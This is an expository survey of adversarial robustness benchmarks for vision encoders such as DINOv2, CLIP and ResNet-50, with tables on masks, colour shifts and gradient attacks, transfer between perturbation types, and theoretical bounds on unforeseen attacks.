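Zimmerli and colleagues tested many more standard encoders, but with attacks that don't use the model. The 36 models have between 20 million and 2.9 billion weights and were trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The CLIP models classified images zero-shot. The original DINO, MAE and PaliGemma (a Google vision-language model) each used a linear head on frozen features.

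Five of the six categories are the colour shifts, circular masks, polygon masks, replaced backgrounds and ImageNet-C corruptions described earlier. The sixth is ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. These images have no clean originals, so Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the attack success rate from the drop in accuracy relative to ordinary photographs of the same classes. They used a similar estimate for ImageNet-C. On 19 attacks where they could also measure the true rate, the estimate was about 3.1 points too low on average.

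The overall score is the mean of the six category averages, so each category counts equally regardless of how many tests it contains. The table gives attack success rates in percent for seven of the models, so lower is better. G stands for "giant", and SO400M is a large SigLIP architecture.

| Model | Colour | Circular masks | Polygon masks | Background | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
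| DINOv2-G | 1.9 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 10.3 |
| DINOv2-L | 2.0 | 21.2 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 19.4 | 12.6 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 3.6 | 35.9 | 20.5 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 4.0 | 15.6 |
| SwinV2-L | 3.2 | 9.5 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 29.7 | 16.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 9.6 | 51.9 | 38.9 | 22.6 | 24.8 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.4 | 80.4 | 81.9 | 19.7 | 39.3 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
| MAE | 21.4 | 90.4 | 89.1 | 60.5 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 65.8 |

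DINOv2-G has the lowest or joint lowest attack success rate of all 36 models in four categories. SwinV2-L does best against circular masks, and SigLIP 2 does best on ImageNet-R. Zimmerli and colleagues describe the large SigLIP models as nearly matching DINOv2-G, but this overstates their robustness. Attacks succeeded about one and a half times as often against SigLIP 2 as against DINOv2-G, and almost twice as often against the original SigLIP, whose mean attack success rate is 18.9%.

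It is debatable whether ImageNet-R belongs in the score, because a sketch of a dog is a different picture rather than an altered photograph. SigLIP 2 ranks ahead of SwinV2-L across all six categories, but without ImageNet-R, SwinV2-L leads with a mean of 14.2% against 17.9%. The paper itself reports 8.7% for DINOv2-G in a table that omits ImageNet-R. Of the 16 CLIP and SigLIP encoders, 13 beat DINOv2-G on ImageNet-R. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that very large training sets may already contain such pictures, in which case ImageNet-R would partly measure whether an encoder has seen similar images before.

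SigLIP 2's advantage over the original SigLIP is also less clear than it appears from the means. Its clean accuracy in this study was 74.1%, compared with 80.8% for the original, so its attack success rate is measured on fewer and perhaps easier images. When the rates are converted to robust accuracy, the original scores about 76% on colour shifts and SigLIP 2 about 71%. Both score about 62% on ImageNet-C. A content filter built on SigLIP 2 might therefore be no more robust to these changes than one built on the original.

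The models differ most on the masks. On the easy ten-class test that people also took, with the 6-7-2 mask at opacity 128, DINOv2-B scored 86.5%, a CLIP ViT-B/16 69.1% and a supervised ViT-B 59.5%. The otherwise weak ResNet-50 reached 87.2% after fine-tuning on a different mask, so a small network can handle masks if its training includes them.

### Model size and training data

Zimmerli and colleagues fitted the mean attack success rate (ASR, in percent) to the number of training images $n$ and the number of weights $p$, first separately:

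$$\text{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} n, \qquad \text{ASR} = 141.18 - 13.39\,\log_{10} p.$$

Ten times as many images therefore goes with a rate about 3 points lower, and ten times as many weights with a rate about 13 points lower. But developers usually train big models on big datasets, and the correlation between the two quantities was 0.59. Fitting both together gives

$$\text{ASR} = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} n - 12.53\,\log_{10} p.$$

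In the joint formula, ten times as many images goes with a fall of only half a point for models of equal size. Most of the apparent benefit of data in the first formula seems to come from larger models being trained on more images. Zimmerli and colleagues converted model size and number of images into uncorrelated combinations before fitting the joint formula. If they kept both combinations, the result is the same as ordinary regression, so the conversion doesn't remove the uncertainty caused by the correlation.

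The formula also predicts attack success rates poorly for individual models. It gives 20% for DINOv2-G and 30% for SwinV2-L, but the measured rates are 10.3% and 16.8%. A platform that chose the largest encoder would have picked PaliGemma, for which the formula gives 14% but the measured rate is 32%.

Comparisons within a family are more informative. The four DINOv2 models, all trained using the same 142 million images, have mean rates of 32.6% (23 million weights), 22.1% (87 million), 12.6% (306 million) and 10.3% (1.14 billion). But the training method changes along with the size. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy point out in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* that Meta trained only the largest model from scratch and distilled the others from it. They also note that MAE does poorly with a linear head and that its developers used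 partial fine-tuning to improve it. The head may therefore explain much of MAE's last place. MAE's clean accuracy was only 52.3%.

Comparing two CLIP ViT-L/14 models from the MetaCLIP project isolates the effect of data better, since they share an architecture. The one trained on 400 million images has a mean rate of 27.1%, and the one trained on 2.5 billion has 24.3%. DINOv2 does much better than either with far fewer images, which Zimmerli and colleagues attribute to careful selection of its training set. This explanation is plausible, but DINOv2 also differs from CLIP in its training objective and in how it classifies, so the comparison can't show that selection was the cause.

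The type of pretraining made little difference on average. Mean attack success was 27.9% for contrastive models, 28.4% for self-supervised ones and 34.3% for supervised ones, and the groups overlapped widely. The self-supervised group contains both the best model in the study and the worst.

More labelled data sometimes reduced one weakness. BEiTv2 is a self-supervised encoder that is then fine-tuned on labels. When it was fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K alone, replacing the background with smooth random noise fooled it 61.1% of the time, while a black background fooled it only 9.8% of the time. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-21K first lowered the rate for noise backgrounds to 23.9%, but barely changed the rate for colour shifts, which went from 4.1% to 4.0%.

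### Why size helps against fixed changes but not against gradients

Zimmerli and colleagues' perturbations make DINOv2-L misclassify only about one in eight of the images it originally classified correctly, but AutoAttack's gradient search reduces its accuracy to zero at half the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget. A linear approximation shows how both results can hold.

Let $m$ be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival, and let $w$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the $d$ pixel values. A small change $\delta$ alters the lead by roughly $w \cdot \delta$. If every pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, the ups and downs mostly cancel, and the typical change in the lead is $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. An attacker who knows $w$ can choose every sign so that the effects add up, which reduces the lead by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. When the entries of $w$ are similar in size,

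$$\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\varepsilon\|w\|_2} \approx \sqrt{d} = \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388.$$

Suppose an encoder's lead is 100 times the typical effect of random noise. Random noise of that size will not fool it in practice, but an attacker can fool it with only about a quarter of the perturbation budget. Even if the lead doubled, the attacker would not need the whole budget.

Masks and colour shifts are much larger than this noise and don't vary independently from pixel to pixel, but like the noise, they are chosen without using the model's gradient. A larger encoder can become better at handling such changes by learning from more varied pictures, while still falling far short of the margin it would need against a gradient attack. Zimmerli and colleagues didn't test gradient attacks, which they suggest for future work, so their formulas don't describe how size affects robustness to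 them.

Kaufmann and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that varied the attacker's knowledge. They applied the eight core attacks to 1,000 images in three ways: with random settings, with settings optimised on a standard ResNet-50, and with settings optimised on the model under test. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Model | Random settings | Optimised on ResNet-50 | Optimised on the model itself |
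|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, standard | 74.7 | 67.7 | 12.2 |
| ViT-small, standard | 69.2 | 60.0 | 6.5 |
| Swin-small, hardened | 58.2 | 50.4 | 21.4 |

The hardened network is last in the first two columns and first in the third. These attacks were probably weaker than those in the main results, since the ResNet-50 scored 13.2% when attacked directly, compared with 1.6% there, but the reversal is still large. An uploader who doesn't know which encoder the filter uses may do less damage to a standard model than to a hardened one. Once the attacker has the weights, as with any public encoder, the third column applies.

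In the same experiment, perturbations computed on the hardened Swin-small fooled every standard model more often than perturbations computed on another standard model did. This supports Awad and colleagues' disputed finding that hardened models make good surrogates even against standard victims.

### Seven self-supervised encoders and a supervised one

The models in the scaling study differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell what pretraining contributes. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) reduced these differences in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* by comparing eight ResNet-50 encoders, all trained on the ImageNet-1K images. One was trained with labels, and the other seven with the self-supervised methods DINO, MoCo v3, SimCLR, SwAV, BYOL, Barlow Twins and VICReg. BYOL, like DINO, trains one copy of a network to match another. Barlow Twins and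 VICReg discourage different parts of the embedding from repeating the same information.

The table gives scores in percent with the encoder frozen. The ImageNet and transfer columns show classification accuracy, with transfer averaged over several smaller datasets. The segmentation column shows mean overlap for assigning a class to every pixel of Pascal VOC photographs, and the detection column shows mean average precision for finding people in the INRIA Person dataset.

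| Pretraining | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Transfer, attacked | Segmentation, attacked | Detection, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 38.9 | 36.6 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 20.5 | 14.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 34.5 | 31.2 | 16.5 | 18.0 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 34.2 | 35.6 | 18.9 | 22.0 |
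| SwAV | 75.3 | 32.6 | 32.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 19.3 | 13.1 |

Standard networks keep 32% to 41% accuracy on ImageNet here because the figure averages over many attacks, some of them very weak, such as one that changes a single pixel. The supplement lists $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.25 and 1 for PGD, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale, since a budget of 1 on the 0 to 1 scale would allow any image. The larger budget is then a quarter of the usual one. The scores are useful for comparing the eight encoders with one another, but they shouldn't be compared with ImageNet-UA scores.

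On ImageNet, Çağatan and colleagues' table shows only four of the seven self-supervised models to be more robust than the supervised one, although they state that self-supervised models are consistently more robust. The supervised encoder keeps higher accuracy under attack than the other three, DINO, SwAV and SimCLR. It loses about the same share of its clean accuracy as DINO (55%) and slightly less than SwAV (57%).

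They also separate attacks computed for each image from universal perturbations. MoCo v3 held up best against both, losing 54% of its accuracy to per-image attacks and 36% or 38% to universal perturbations (the paper gives both figures). The paper calls both SimCLR and DINO the weakest under per-image attacks, but its figures show a larger loss for DINO (64%) than for SimCLR (61%). DINO did much better against universal perturbations, losing 44%, while SwAV and the supervised encoder each lost 50%.

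MoCo became harder to attack with each version, losing 71% of its accuracy over all attacks in the first, 52% in the second and 46% in the third. The second version added layers after the encoder during training and used stronger augmentation. The third added a prediction network, used larger batches and dropped the queue of old embeddings. Çağatan and colleagues credit the improvement mainly to the added layers, which is reasonable but hard to confirm because several things changed at once. In a separate test on BYOL, limiting the augmentations increased the accuracy loss by about 4 points under per-image attacks and by 7 to 9 points under universal ones.

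Longer training raised the accuracy of SwAV and MoCo v3 under per-image attacks by only about one point between early and late checkpoints. Accuracy under universal attacks rose more, from 33% to 40% for SwAV and from 41% to 48% for MoCo v3.

### Linear probing, fine-tuning and other tasks

If the content filter uses a linear head on a frozen encoder, an ImageNet test predicts fairly well how the encoder will rank. Across the eight models, the share of accuracy lost on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the share lost on the transfer datasets (1 would mean an identical order).

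After full fine-tuning, the ImageNet ranking barely predicted robustness to per-image attacks: the rank correlation fell to 0.12. For universal perturbations, it stayed at 0.88. Çağatan and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations exploit weaknesses deeply embedded by pretraining, while fine-tuning can change weaknesses to per-image attacks. With only eight models, either correlation could change noticeably if one encoder moved a few places in the ranking.

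The ranking changed most in a test on CIFAR-10 with a single-step gradient attack. With linear heads, the supervised encoder kept the highest accuracy (42.8%) and SwAV the lowest (19.4%). After full fine-tuning, SwAV had the highest (79.9%) and the supervised encoder the lowest (62.3%).

To find out whether the head or the encoder was responsible, Çağatan and colleagues compared how far the attack turned the head's scores $s$ with how far it turned the embedding $z$. With $s'$ and $z'$ as the values after the attack, their ratio is

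$$D = \frac{\text{mean}\,\big(1 - \cos(s, s')\big)}{\text{mean}\,\big(1 - \cos(z, z')\big)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the scores change direction more than the embedding does. With linear heads on CIFAR-10, SwAV had a ratio of 3.1 and lost 79% of its accuracy, while SimCLR had a ratio of 1.5 and lost 58%. Across the datasets, the ratio accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy loss between models, but only 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. So a linear head that magnifies small movements of the embedding may explain part of an encoder's apparent fragility. Çağatan and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack with many steps could give different results.

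The encoders differ little in segmentation under attack. On Pascal VOC, every model lost between 73% and 78% of its score, leaving scores between 16.5 and 20.5. Çağatan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the attacks mainly exploit the segmentation layers rather than the encoder. The attacks may also have been strong enough to push every model's score close to the minimum.

Detection does separate the encoders, but in a different order from attacks on ImageNet. VICReg drops from third to seventh, while DINO rises from sixth to first. The supervised model lost the most on COCO (67%) and on INRIA Person when training also updated the encoder (89%), but with the encoder frozen on INRIA Person, BYOL, VICReg and SimCLR all lost more. The paper's description of the supervised model as consistently weak in detection is therefore only partly right. A company that used one encoder for both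 a filter and a person detector couldn't judge the detector by testing the filter.

### Where rankings hold and where they reverse

Rankings are most stable across perturbations that aren't tailored to the model. In Zimmerli and colleagues' study, DINOv2-G had the lowest mean fooling rate and also the lowest rate on its most damaging test, at 26.6%, compared with 47.2% for SwinV2-L, 65.9% for SigLIP 2 SO400M and 99.6% for ResNet-50. The same mask tended to be the most damaging for every model in a family, so an uploader who knows only that the filter uses some version of CLIP can make a good guess at which mask to try.

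Even here, the strength of the perturbation can reverse the ranking. Two of the CLIP ViT-L/14 encoders have the same architecture, but one was trained on 2 billion images automatically filtered for quality and the other on the 2.5 billion images in the larger MetaCLIP set. Faint circular masks at opacity 50 fooled the first 15.0% of the time and the second 18.8%. At opacity 80 the two encoders were level, and at opacity 140 the rates were 87.7% and 77.3%, so anyone who tested only at opacity 50 would have picked the wrong encoder for opacity 140. Zimmerli and colleagues suspect the ranking reversed because the quality filter had removed pictures of partly hidden objects.

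A pretraining method's rank also changes with the architecture. In Çağatan and colleagues' tests, MoCo v3 lost a smaller share of its accuracy than DINO with ResNet-50 (46% versus 55%) but a larger share with ViT-B (51% versus 42%).

Robustness can also change between versions of an encoder. In the scaling study, the original DINO ViT-B has a mean attack success rate of 45.6%, while the same-sized DINOv2-B has 22.1%. The rate is nearly the same for the base-sized SigLIP (30.5%) and SigLIP 2 (29.8%). None of these studies includes DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, and DINOv2's results are a poor substitute for testing it.

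## Whether robustness to one perturbation carries over to another

A defender facing an unknown threat needs robustness gained against one perturbation to carry over to others. In experiments it usually does to some extent, but how much depends on the training perturbation, its budget and the network's design.

### Training a network against each attack in turn

The most direct test is to train a separate network against each attack and run every attack on every network. The results form a matrix with a row for each training attack and a column for each test attack. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* did this with $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_1$, JPEG and Elastic perturbations. Kang, Sun and colleagues added Fog, Snow and Gabor in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA and trained 48 networks in all.

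Both studies trained ResNet-50s on 100 ImageNet classes. For each training image, the program picked a wrong class at random, drew a perturbation budget between zero and the maximum, and altered the image within that budget to make the network predict that class. The tests also targeted a random wrong class. Such attacks are easier to resist than attacks that succeed with any wrong answer, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on a harder test.

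The table shows part of the matrix. The scores are UARs, which compare a network's accuracy with that of networks trained against the test attack. Pixel budgets are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trained against | Training budget | Score against that attack | Score against $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard) | – | – | 7.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 16/255 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| $\ell_2$ | 9.4 | 88.5 | 79.6 |
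| $\ell_1$ | 1,200 | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic | 8 pixels | 91 | 31 |

All these networks, even the one trained only on warps, resist $\ell_\infty$ perturbations far better than the standard network. But the benefit shrinks as the training perturbation becomes less like faint noise over the whole image. Transfer also differs by direction, since the $\ell_2$ network scores 79.6 against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, while the $\ell_\infty$ network scores only 60.0 against $\ell_2$ perturbations.

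Training with a larger perturbation budget can raise or lower robustness to other perturbation types. Increasing the $\ell_1$ budget from 300 to 1,200 raised the $\ell_\infty$ score from 50 to 59. Increasing the Elastic budget from 2 to 8 pixels raised the Elastic score from 68 to 91 but lowered the $\ell_\infty$ score from 37 to 31. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* also found that training on Elastic warps of four pixels or more improved accuracy against large warps but reduced it against all four other perturbation types.

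Training on $\ell_2$ perturbations improved scores against every other attack except Fog, including Elastic, Snow and Gabor, which look nothing like $\ell_2$ noise. Still, the best mean score over the six unforeseen attacks was about 51, even with training on both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. When networks were trained and tested on the same attack, the best scores were all above 80 and often above 90.

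### Training on ℓ2 or on ℓ∞ perturbations

Most released hardened models were trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, but $\ell_2$ training may prepare a model better for an unknown threat. The table gives the 2019 results for both. The last column is mUAR, the mean score over the six unforeseen attacks.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy (%) | Score against $\ell_\infty$ | Score against $\ell_2$ | mUAR |
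|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard) | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 2/255 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $\ell_2$ 0.6 | 86.6 | 38.0 | 49.4 | 27.1 |
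| $\ell_2$ 1.2 | 85.9 | 49.7 | 60.1 | 33.3 |
| $\ell_2$ 2.4 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| $\ell_2$ 4.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| $\ell_2$ 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $\ell_2$ 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

With small budgets, $\ell_\infty$-trained and $\ell_2$-trained networks with similar clean accuracy also have similar mUAR. Raising the $\ell_\infty$ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255 lowers mUAR from 42.3 to 31.8, while $\ell_2$ training keeps improving it up to a budget of 9.4. Kang, Sun and colleagues suggest that training with large $\ell_\infty$ budgets overfits to $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks' score against $\ell_2$ attacks also drops from 73.6 to 41.9, which supports this explanation because $\ell_2$ is about as close to $\ell_\infty$ as any attack in the study.

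Results on the later version of ImageNet-UA also favour $\ell_2$ training, but for a narrower reason. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResNet-50s on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | Standard | Trained on $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Trained on $\ell_2$ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
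| Wood | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| UA2 (mean of the eight attacks) | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

The $\ell_2$ network's higher UA2 comes entirely from JPEG. Across the other seven attacks, the $\ell_\infty$ network averages 10.4% and the $\ell_2$ network 10.2%. Both kinds of training helped noticeably against Wood, Snow and Glitch but barely helped against Kaleidoscope and Gabor.

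The way JPEG combines its coefficients may explain part of the gap. Its transform preserves Euclidean length within each block, so small changes to all 64 coefficients produce only a moderate $\ell_2$ change. But those changes can add up at one pixel and move it about seven times as far as any single coefficient moved, which could take the image outside the $\ell_\infty$ set. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B hardened against $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 kept 52.6% and 39.0% accuracy under the same JPEG attack.

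The advantage also depends on a large enough $\ell_2$ budget. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal trained ResNet-18s on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They measured union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly under both the training attack and a new one. A network trained on $\ell_2$ perturbations of only 0.5 had 85.0% accuracy against them, but 1.3% when the attacker could also warp the image. For a network trained on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 34.3%. On CIFAR-10, neither kind of training protected against warps. Accuracy fell to 0.8% after $\ell_2$ training and 4.4% after $\ell_\infty$ training.

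In the same tests, an attack that recolours the image didn't fool the $\ell_\infty$ networks on any image they had classified correctly under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. So someone who tested only recolouring would have thought the robustness carried over completely.

### How the design of the network affects transfer

Singh and colleagues showed that a small change to a network's first layers can greatly improve how well robustness to one perturbation carries over to another. A vision transformer normally starts with a patch stem, which cuts the image into separate patches of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a vector. ConvNeXt does the same with 4 × 4 patches. A convolutional stem replaces the patch stem with a few small, overlapping filters that reduce the resolution gradually and add few weights to the network.

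The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of three small networks trained on ImageNet with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 4/255, with and without the convolutional stem. Accuracy is measured under AutoAttack with budgets of 4/255 for $\ell_\infty$, 2 for $\ell_2$ and 75 for $\ell_1$. The third network, Isotropic ConvNeXt, processes patches like a transformer but uses convolutions instead of attention. The basic recipe starts from random weights, while the full recipe starts from a network with standard training and adds heavy data augmentation and longer adversarial training.

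| Network | Stem | Basic: $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ | Full: $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | patch | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 | 48.6 | 38.0 | 14.9 |
| ConvNeXt-T | convolutional | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | patch | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 | 44.2 | 36.6 | 14.9 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 27.9 |
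| ViT-S | patch | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 | 44.0 | 37.5 | 15.1 |
| ViT-S | convolutional | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |

With the basic recipe, the new stem raised ConvNeXt-T's $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by only half a point, but it raised $\ell_2$ accuracy by 11.3 points and more than doubled $\ell_1$ accuracy. Testing only $\ell_\infty$ accuracy would have shown almost no benefit from the change.

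Starting from a pretrained network also helped, raising $\ell_\infty$ accuracy in all six cases and $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ accuracy in five, with small losses for the ViT-S with a patch stem. The pretraining used the same ImageNet-1k images, so the benefit didn't come from extra data. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21k didn't help further. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to harden an existing encoder instead of training a new one.

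The stem also changed the effect of data augmentation. Adding heavy augmentation to the pretrained ConvNeXt-T raised $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by about five points with either stem, but $\ell_2$ accuracy rose by 5.4 points with the convolutional stem and fell by 4.3 with the patch stem. Training for 300 passes over the data instead of 50 improved $\ell_\infty$ accuracy by 2.0 to 5.7 points in every case, but often left $\ell_1$ accuracy unchanged or slightly lower.

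### Masks with new shapes and new colours

Transfer can also fail between two versions of the same perturbation. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of three ResNet-50s for three passes over the data, with the geometric masks described earlier applied at opacity 64 to half the training images. The masks for the first network used a single triangle pattern (3-4-2) in one colour scheme. The second network's masks used the same pattern in two colour schemes, and the third's were drawn at random from 48 patterns in those two schemes.

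All three fine-tuned networks handled new shapes well. Masks made of five-sided and twenty-sided polygons fooled the original ResNet-50 on 38.7% and 46.8% of the images it had classified correctly, but fooled each fine-tuned network on less than 16%. Changing the number of polygons or outlines made little difference. The network trained on a single pattern at opacity 64 did only slightly worse at opacity 128, where the masks were much heavier than those in training.

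The networks were also robust to a mask rotated by 45 degrees. This is weaker evidence, because the rotated mask left part of the picture uncovered and fooled even the original network only 25.8% of the time.

Robustness carried over less well to new colours. The network trained on one colour scheme was more vulnerable to both other schemes. All three networks did worse on a scheme that none had been trained on, although training on two schemes made the drop smaller. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that networks learn to ignore shape and colour separately and that robustness "fails to transfer" to new colours.

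That conclusion seems too strong, because the variety of shapes in training also mattered. On masks with both new shapes and the new colours, the network trained on random patterns beat the others by 18 points. It was trained on no more colour schemes than the network trained on one pattern in two schemes, so the extra shapes seem to have helped it cope with unfamiliar colours. A content filter could use random masks in the same way, but the experiment used masks with fixed designs and didn't test any that an attacker had optimised against the fine-tuned network.

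Fine-tuning also had a cost. Clean accuracy was between 75% and 77% afterwards, compared with 80.0% for the original network.

### When two perturbations require different features

Some combinations of perturbations may be impossible to resist. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, no classifier does better on average over $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ perturbations than one that always gives the same answer. A task needs only one strong clue and many weak ones to have this property.

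Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each "image" is a list of numbers,

$$x_0 = y, \qquad x_i = \eta y + z_i \quad (i = 1,\dots,d),$$

where the $z_i$ are independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Take $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.05$. The strong clue $x_0$ gives the label exactly. Each weak clue says very little, but their sum is about $+500$ or $-500$ with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is almost always right.

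Now give the attacker an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta = 0.1$ or an $\ell_1$ budget of 2.

- A classifier that reads only $x_0$ resists every $\ell_\infty$ attack, which can move $x_0$ from 1 to 0.9 at most. An $\ell_1$ attack can spend its whole budget on $x_0$ and move it from 1 to $-1$, so this classifier is always wrong.
- A classifier that adds up the weak clues resists $\ell_1$ attacks, which can change the sum by only 2. But an $\ell_\infty$ attack can subtract 0.1 from each of the 10,000 values, which turns a sum of $+500$ into $-500$.

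No combination of the two does better on average. Suppose the $\ell_\infty$ attacker subtracts $2\eta$ from every weak clue in an image with label $+1$. The result has $x_0 = 1$ and weak clues centred on $-\eta$. An image with label $-1$ already has weak clues centred on $-\eta$, so it has the same distribution once the $\ell_1$ attacker raises $x_0$ from $-1$ to $1$. No classifier can tell these attacked images apart. A classifier that labels a share $p$ of them $+1$ is right on a share $p$ of those with label $+1$ and $1-p$ of those with label $-1$, which averages to one half. The same holds with the labels swapped, so average accuracy over the two attacks can't exceed 50%.

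The conflict depends on the budgets. With an $\ell_1$ budget below 1, the classifier that reads only $x_0$ would resist both attacks.

Real images may not behave like this, and training one network against two attacks gives some indication of whether they do. Kang, Sun and colleagues attacked each training image both ways and trained the network on whichever attack gave the higher loss. There was little conflict between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$. With budgets of 8/255 and 9.4, the network scored 80.0 against $\ell_\infty$ and 87.3 against $\ell_2$, almost the same as a network trained on $\ell_2$ alone.

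$\ell_\infty$ and Elastic were harder to combine, and the conflict grew with the budgets, as it did in the artificial task. At 4/255 and 2 pixels, the network trained on both scored 68 against $\ell_\infty$ and 63 against Elastic, compared with 72 and 68 for networks trained on only one. At 16/255 and 8 pixels, it scored 69 and 43, compared with 89 and 91.

But poor training could explain some of these losses. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 and $\ell_1$ 1,200 together scored 44 against $\ell_\infty$ and 62 against $\ell_1$. Training on the same $\ell_1$ budget alone gave 59 and 87. Weights that resist both types better therefore exist for this architecture, and the joint training must have failed to find them.

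### A bound on the damage from a new attack

Dai and colleagues give a more general account of when robustness carries over. Let $S(x)$ be the set of perturbed images that the defender prepared for and $T(x)$ a larger set that contains it. If the new attack is a warp, for example, $T(x)$ contains both the warped images and those in $S(x)$. They define the variation of an encoder $g$ over a threat model $N$ as the average, over images, of the greatest distance between the embeddings of any two allowed versions:

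$$V(g, N) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{x_1, x_2 \in N(x)} \|g(x_1) - g(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average loss when the attacker chooses the worst image in $S(x)$ and in $T(x)$. Suppose the head can magnify distances by at most a factor $\sigma$, and that the loss changes by at most $\rho$ times the change in the head's output. Then

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, V(g, T).$$

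The proof compares, for each image, the worst version in $T(x)$ with the worst in $S(x)$. Both are in $T(x)$, so their embeddings are no further apart than the greatest distance in the definition. The head scales that distance by a factor of at most $\sigma$, and the loss contributes a factor of at most $\rho$, so the two losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times the greatest distance. Averaging over images gives the bound.

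The defender can't compute $V(g,T)$ without knowing $T$. Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function $s$, which limits how much greater the variation over $T$ can be than the variation over $S$. It must increase with its input, never be smaller than its input, and approach zero as its input does. For every encoder that the training method could produce, it must also satisfy $V(g,T) \le s(V(g,S))$. The bound becomes

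$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\, s\big(V(g,S)\big).$$

A defender who reduces the variation over known perturbations then also lowers the upper bound on the damage from unknown ones, even without knowing $s$ exactly. Dai and colleagues built a training method on this idea.

But such a function doesn't always exist. If $S$ contains only the clean image, the variation over $S$ is zero for every encoder, while the variation over $T$ may be anything, so high clean accuracy alone doesn't guarantee robustness. Dai and colleagues proved that a suitable function exists for $\ell_p$ attacks on linear encoders, provided there is a limit on how unevenly the encoders stretch different directions. They didn't prove this for neural networks.

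Instead, they measured variation at 315 checkpoints for each kind of training, saved from 15 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. They then found the smallest multiple that covered all the measurements.

| Known perturbations | New perturbations added | Smallest multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 1.72 |
| $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 1.00 |
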